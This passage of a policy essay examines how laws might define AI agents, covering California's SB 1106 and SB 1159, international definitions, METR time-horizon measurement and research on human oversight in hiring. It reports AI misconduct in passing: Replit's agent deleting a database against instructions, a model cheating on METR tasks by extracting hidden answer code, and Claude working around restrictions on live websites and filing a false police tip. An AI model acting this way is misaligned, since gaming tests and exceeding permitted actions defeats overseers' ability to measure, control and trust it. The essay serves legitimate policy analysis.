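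A shorter version of the exclusion remained, covering a system that only answers a user's direct prompts and "lacks network egress or shell access". It makes little difference, because a system with those limits could hardly act in the world anyway. It also doesn't cover a chatbot that searches the web, which needs network egress. If the chatbot splits a research question into ten searches and revises them as it reads the results, it probably meets the July definition. That outcome is defensible, because the chatbot is then running the same loop as any other agent.

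The new definition also ended mid-phrase, with "operating outside its own" as its last example of acting in the world. Cabaldon presumably meant its own network or environment. The mistake appeared in both the committee's analysis and the bill as amended on July 2, which would have put the unfinished sentence into the Civil Code and the Government Code.

### The end of the bill

The privacy committee approved the amended bill 12 to 0, and nobody registered opposition. The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which collects bills that would cost the state money and decides many of them in a single hearing. The committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) lists the result for SB 1106 as "Hold in committee" and gives no reason. At the same hearing, the committee advanced a bill on automated decision systems and held another on AI in critical infrastructure,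 so it had no general policy of stopping AI bills.

SB 1106 could have advanced until the legislative session ended, around the beginning of September according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here’s what they passed* (2026). It did not, so Cabaldon or another legislator would have to introduce a new bill. The committee gave no reason for its decision, so the decision is not evidence that legislators disliked the definition.

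### AI agents and agentic AI

A legal definition is hard to draft partly because people use "AI agent" and "agentic AI" in different senses. The OECD's February 2026 paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* collected the features that existing definitions mention most often and compared them with the OECD's definition of an AI system. A summary on the OECD's website, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, concludes that the terms are related but not interchangeable.

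The OECD describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, uses tools as needed, and adapts to changing inputs. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up work and pursue complex goals over long periods with minimal human supervision. SB 1106 used "agentic AI" for something closer to an AI agent, because a system could qualify under the July text by breaking a goal into tasks, even if it delegated none of them.

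Osmond and Jego object to definitions that require several agents, and they found such definitions in documents from the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Commission too. A single model with tools, running in a loop, already poses the risks that concern regulators. The OECD's distinction is harmless as a description of how people write about the subject, but in a statute it would let a company avoid the law by giving all the work to one agent. American legislators have copied the OECD's words before, and the Center's proposal for SB 1106 came close to repeating them.

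Singapore took a more relaxed approach. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from its media and technology regulator, IMDA, says there is "no consensus on what defines an agent" and instead lists common features, such as some independent planning and action over several steps towards a goal the user has set. It focuses on agents built on language models but notes that others use deterministic rules.

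The framework separates an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy, while the July text combined them. The action-space is the range of actions the agent's tools and permissions allow. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide when and how to act, which depends on its instructions and on human involvement. IMDA describes four levels of involvement, from a human who approves every step to one who only observes, and the software is an agent at all four. An agent with a company's bank password therefore has a large action-space even if a manager confirms every payment.

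IMDA can define agents loosely because its framework is voluntary, and nobody pays a fine for misjudging whether a product is an agent. IMDA can also revise the text quickly. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports an update on May 20, four months after the launch, with case studies and new advice on multi-agent systems and third-party agents. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* says that over 60 organizations had sent comments.

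### Definitions in force elsewhere

The Center for AI and Digital Policy told the committee that SB 1106 would be the first federal or state law to define agentic AI. That seems right for the term "agentic AI", but nearly every state already defines an "electronic agent" in its version of UETA, and the 2018 defense statute mentions "an intelligent software agent" as one kind of AI.

Other recent laws define AI but not agents. Mississippi's *House Bill 1723* (2026), in the version sent to the governor, consists of little more than a definition of AI. It still uses the phrase "human-defined objectives", which the OECD dropped in 2023, and does not mention agents. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, defines AI systems, high-impact AI and generative AI, but as enacted it does not define an agent. China's 2023 measures on generative AI services define the technology by its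 ability to produce content such as text and images, which covers an agent writing emails better than one making purchases.

In March 2026, Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI in major treaties, statutes or regulations, though their survey did not cover China or South Korea. Forkast's *What is agent compliance*, from the trade press, also reports that no country has enacted a comprehensive statute on AI agents. Some guidance does define the term directly. New Zealand's business ministry, for example, describes agentic AI as performing tasks for a user by "designing its workflow and using available tools".

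Osmond and Jego based their own definition on six developers' documents. It describes a system that plans and carries out multi-step actions through tools "with minimal human intervention once objectives are set", while "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". The last phrase is a mistake in a legal definition. Replit's agent ignored its instructions when it deleted the database, so on a literal reading it would have stopped counting as agentic AI just when a regulator would most want it to count.

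### A law that leaves agents undefined

On the day SB 1106 stalled, the Assembly passed another of Cabaldon's bills, SB 1159, by 74 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30. The law amends seven state acts, including those on public records, open meetings and environmental review, so that "person" and similar terms do not include AI systems, "autonomous agents" or robots. It uses California's general definition of AI but does not define agents or robots, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026).

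In its findings, the legislature worried that software could file thousands or millions of requests for records, or flood a public consultation with comments that no human had thought about. The act therefore lets people use agents to deal with public bodies as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". It also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a human took part.

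A definition of "autonomous agent" would have added little to the act. It treats agents and other AI systems the same way, so a public body never has to distinguish between them. The limit on people who use these systems depends on the number of requests received, which officials can count without knowing anything about the software.

The act is less clear about companies. A corporation is a "person" that can request public records, but the permission to use agents mentions only natural persons. If the hiring agent asks state agencies for records about all 400 applicants, an agency might reply that the request came from software, which is not a person. The company would answer that it made the request itself and used the agent as a tool. The company's argument is better, and it would be stronger if a recruiter had approved each request. But 400 requests in one afternoon would be hard to call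 ordinary participation, whoever approved them.

### The hiring agent under each wording

The second agent in the table is the search agent that the hiring agent creates when it runs short of candidates.

| Wording | Approval of every action | Approval of the final offer only | No approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1106, June | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| SB 1106, July | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
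| The Center's proposal | Only with a second agent | Only with a second agent | Only with a second agent |
| The analysts' sample | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| OECD, "AI agent" | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| OECD, "agentic AI" | Probably not | Only with a second agent | Only with a second agent |
| Osmond and Jego | Probably not | Covered | Covered |

Coverage under the June text depended on what a system was capable of doing, so the approval setting made no difference. A developer could still have avoided coverage by turning off the random choice of words, or by keeping the agent inside the company's network and having ordinary programs handle everything sent outside it. In the second case, the agent would write its rejections to a database, and a conventional mail program would send the same emails to the 360 applicants overnight.

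Under the July text, a company that requires approval of every action could argue that its agent waits for consent. One good reply is that the definition is about what a system "can" do, and the same software can run without approval as soon as someone changes the setting. Another is that the agent changes its plans without asking. If few applicants answer the phone in the morning, it may propose calling in the evening. The recruiter approves each call, but the agent has already adjusted its behavior by the time she sees the proposal.

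The first reply fails if a vendor sells a version in which nobody can switch the approval step off. The second then depends on whether "behavior" includes planning, and a court could reasonably decide that it means only what the agent does to the outside world. A developer might therefore avoid the July text by building in a mandatory approval button, even if a recruiter could press it 360 times without reading anything. Just instructing the agent to wait for approval should not be enough, since Replit's agent had such an instruction. The drafters could have closed this gap by deleting "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent", or by adding the analysts' term "semi-autonomously".

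SB 1106 placed no duties on private companies, so they had no reason to try to avoid it. Its July version would have added agentic AI to a yearly inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies, including California State University. If the university used the hiring agent to fill a warehouse job, the agent would already belong in the inventory because it ranks applicants. The new term would have extended the inventory to agents that make no decisions about people, such as one that pays the university's invoices.

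## Whether capability, human oversight and effects can serve as legal tests

An official applying the July version of SB 1106 would have had to establish what a system can do and whether it waits for a person's consent. Under a law about effects, an official would need evidence of what happened to the people concerned. Researchers have tried to measure all three, and their results show which tests a regulator could apply in practice.

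### The length of task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an agent should complete with a given probability. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent usually works several times faster than the expert, so the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can run by itself.

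METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and b is 1 (a round number for illustration), the 80% horizon is 10 hours and the 99% horizon is about 24 minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A statute that covers systems "capable of" week-long work would have to specify how often they must succeed.

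The horizon has grown quickly. In March, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, compared with about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a human about a working week, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, and the length was doubling every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. If developers whose best models now manage four hours improved at the same rate, a law with a 40-hour threshold meant for today's strongest models would cover them a year later.

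The same proportional increase in an AI system's time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

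### How far to trust the number

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the result "extremely noisy", Understanding AI reported. The model had solved so many of the hardest tasks that METR had little left to test it on. In May 2026 METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Human completion times are harder to measure for longer tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, again mostly with estimated times. The results also depend on the statistical method. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, some recent time-horizon estimates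 fell by up to 20%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under all the assumptions it tested. But a systematic error in the measured human completion times, as large as the differences between the people tested, could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A model measured at 40 hours might then belong anywhere between about 17 and 92. If legal duties began at 40 hours, such an error could determine whether a company had them, even though it would matter little for estimating how fast AI is improving.

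The horizon also describes only one kind of work. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check. In November it added tasks that require judgment, such as designing an evaluation that METR could use in its own research. According to Faisal, staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations good enough to use, though Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave its own office work to six models, including the two that lead its capability index, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

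Data from inside the AI companies show how much measured capability depends on the required success rate. OpenAI published figures on its own staff's use of agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). Without help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) calculated from company data that agents reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which is one objection to Naam's comparison. The comparison is still a good reason not to treat a score on tidy software tasks as a measure of office work in general.

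The company can't fully check its agent's choice of warehouse workers, because it never learns how most of the 360 rejected applicants would have done the job. Even a precise time horizon would therefore be weak evidence of whether the agent is good at hiring.

### One model, three scores

METR cannot test a model by itself, so its score measures the model together with a scaffold, the software that supplies tools and runs the agent's loop. METR tries out the combination on a small set of tasks before the main test. If the scaffold includes a tool for running code, the model can read the error message and fix its program instead of guessing whether it works. The model may also fail because the scaffold cuts it off before the last step.

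Scoring rules can matter even more. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
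| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the suite's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. It added that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

A statute with a 40-hour limit would cover this model under two of the methods and exempt it under METR's usual one. The legislature, or an agency with delegated power, would have to set the scoring rules and specify the scaffold. Otherwise a developer that wanted a low score could submit its model with poor tools, and a customer could add better ones afterwards. The regulator would also need its own right of access to the model. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the published report, and it warned readers not to treat the test as formal oversight.

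### Five roles for the user

Measures of oversight are based on what the human does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role of an agent's user, much as SAE's driving levels depend on what the human driver still has to do.

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and the agent helps on request |
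| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and either can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or reaches a step that needs consent |
| 5 | Observer | The user can watch the agent and stop it |

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can run a very strong model at level 1, the lowest level of autonomy, or a weak one at level 5, the highest. The paper also proposes "autonomy certificates", issued by an outside body, that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A regulator could check the certificate before release, provided that the agent could not move to a higher level afterwards.

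The levels fit the hiring agent imperfectly. A recruiter who confirms every action clicks about 400 times more often than one who approves only the final offer. But neither contributes to the plan or tells the agent what she knows about warehouse work, so both seem to be approvers at level 4. This is a strength of the scheme, because the number of clicks does not show how much influence a recruiter has. However, a regulator applying the scheme has to find out what the recruiter contributes, which the product's settings do not record.

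Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes AI agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is how far an agent can affect its surroundings. If the company takes away the hiring agent's telephone and payment card, the agent's efficacy falls, but its autonomy may stay the same. Goal complexity is how hard an agent's goals are to break down and achieve, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle.

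A legislator could use such a profile to attach each duty to the property that creates the risk. For example, spending limits could depend on efficacy, whether or not the software counts as an agent for any other purpose. But each dimension needs its own thresholds, and there is no agreed way to score the dimensions.

### What people do with the approval button

Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without asking for approval more often than new users do. The agent can ask before each action or proceed automatically. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions of experience.

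The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for beginners. Anthropic attributes this to people switching from checking each step to watching for trouble. These users would seem to have become less careful under a law that measured oversight by counting approvals, but more careful under one that counted interruptions.

Neither count measures whether people interrupted at the right moments. Programmers can also spot errors more easily than recruiters, because faulty code often fails visibly when run, whereas a wrongly rejected applicant drops off the list with no sign of a mistake.

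Outsiders usually have less information than Anthropic did. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, documented 30 agents from public material and correspondence with developers. It found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Of 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. The index also found that business platforms often operated at level 1 or 2 while a customer was designing an agent and at levels 3 to 5 once the agent was in use. A regulator that classified such a product by watching a demonstration could easily record the wrong level.

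### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Oversight-based definitions assume that a human reviewer changes the outcome when the software is wrong. Experiments on hiring give reasons to doubt this.

In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, others one programmed to be fair. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final choices, but participants' own biases still affected those choices. Participants said in later interviews that they put their company's interests ahead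 of fairness. The researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found an even stronger effect in *No Thoughts Just AI*, which asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations with simulated AI advice. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favored one group, participants favored the same group in up to 90% of cases. Some were still influenced even when they thought the recommendations were poor. The participants weren't filling real vacancies or answering to an employer, so the 90% figure may not apply to working recruiters.

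A legal test based on human oversight may become less reliable as agents improve, because reviewers have less reason to stay alert. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 résumés. Recruiters given a high-quality AI tool put in less effort and judged less accurately than those given a visibly weaker one.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) explains that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what that person should do. She might be there to correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons, treat the person affected with dignity, or take the blame, and these jobs require different skills and working conditions. The article also criticizes the assumption that a human and a machine together will have the strengths of both. A hurried reviewer may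 add delay without catching any errors, and her presence may make the result look more trustworthy than it is. The article argues that the law should specify the reviewer's role and regulate the whole arrangement, including her training and workload.

One reply to their argument is that review works when the reviewer has time, information and authority. The best evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

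The hotline staff could compare the score with the allegation and the family's records, where a wrong score may look odd. Bias across 400 job applications is harder to notice because each rejection can look reasonable by itself. A recruiter with time, information and authority may therefore catch the agent misreading a qualification but not notice that it ranks women lower. California's three conditions for human involvement test for review of individual decisions, but detecting this kind of bias requires someone to examine the totals.

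### Review after the fact

A company could let its agent act freely and check the records later, but the agent may do things the company did not intend. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

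In July, one model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Detecting and reporting the incident took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

One incident doesn't show how long detection usually takes, and Anthropic did eventually find out from the records what had happened. But few employers know as much about agents as Anthropic does. The warehouse company wants to fill its job in three weeks, so if it took two months to discover that its agent had rejected people for a bad reason, somebody else would already have the job. Later review is more useful for actions a company can undo, such as a mistaken calendar entry, or for finding patterns before the next vacancy.

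### Regulating conduct without defining the technology

Casey and Lemley would avoid many of these measurements. *You Might Be a Robot* (2020) argues that no definition of a robot is likely to be satisfactory, because the technology changes and people and machines increasingly work together. A definition broad enough to cover future robots tends to include ordinary devices or people using them, while companies have an incentive to design around a narrow one.

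"You Might Be a Robot" mainly recommends regulating "verbs, not nouns". If a legislature objects to deception or dangerous driving, it should forbid that conduct whoever or whatever is responsible. Where the law must treat robots differently, the paper recommends that courts decide case by case, using functional criteria. If a written definition is unavoidable, it should be temporary and preferably written by regulators rather than legislators. Since *Loper Bright*, a federal agency can securely take on that role only if Congress expressly delegates it.

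The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 is an example of a rule about conduct. Congress passed it because software was buying up concert tickets. Its central prohibition forbids people to circumvent the technical measures that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits, and does not depend on a definition of a bot. A person who used an AI agent to do this would break the same rule, and a court would not need to know how the agent worked.

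Rules about conduct can still contain assumptions about technology. In the closing essay of the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, Garcia gives the example of early internet copyright law, which required companies to remove infringing material after a complaint. This worked for large platforms that stored their users' files, but poorly for peer-to-peer networks, which had no central operator to receive the complaint. A rule that forbids employers to "reject" applicants unfairly has a similar weakness, because it may not cover an agent that never shows the job advert to some potential applicants.

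A stronger objection to relying on effects is that a duty to test a product before release has to apply before the product has harmed anyone, so the law must identify the product some other way. New York City's hiring law, for instance, can require a bias audit only because it defines which tools need one. Forbidding discrimination gives an employer a reason to test its agent, but a small company may not know how, and a developer may not bother if its customers bear the liability. Waiting for harm is also a poor policy where the harm could be catastrophic or victims are unlikely to find out.

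Casey and Lemley's approach therefore works better for liability than for licensing or testing. But tests may not show how an agent will behave once a customer connects it to new tools. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that occasional checks after release give regulators enough information to intervene in time.

### The hiring agent under each test

The hiring agent would have the same METR time horizon in all three approval settings if the model and scaffold stayed the same, and that measure would hardly matter to the applicants. On the five-level scale, the agent is probably at level 4 when a recruiter approves every action or only the final offer, and at level 5 when nobody approves anything.

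A test of effects would compare outcomes for different groups of applicants. Suppose 250 men and 150 women apply, and the agent phones 28 of the men (11.2%) and 12 of the women (8%). The women's rate is 71% of the men's, below the usual warning level of 80%. But if the agent treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about 30% of such vacancies, so one vacancy cannot settle whether the agent discriminates.

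If the same rates continued over ten similar vacancies, chance would produce such a gap only about once in a thousand times. By then the agent would have rejected 3,600 people. The company could find the pattern before using the agent by running it on thousands of old applications, but a law that required this would first have to specify which software needs the test.
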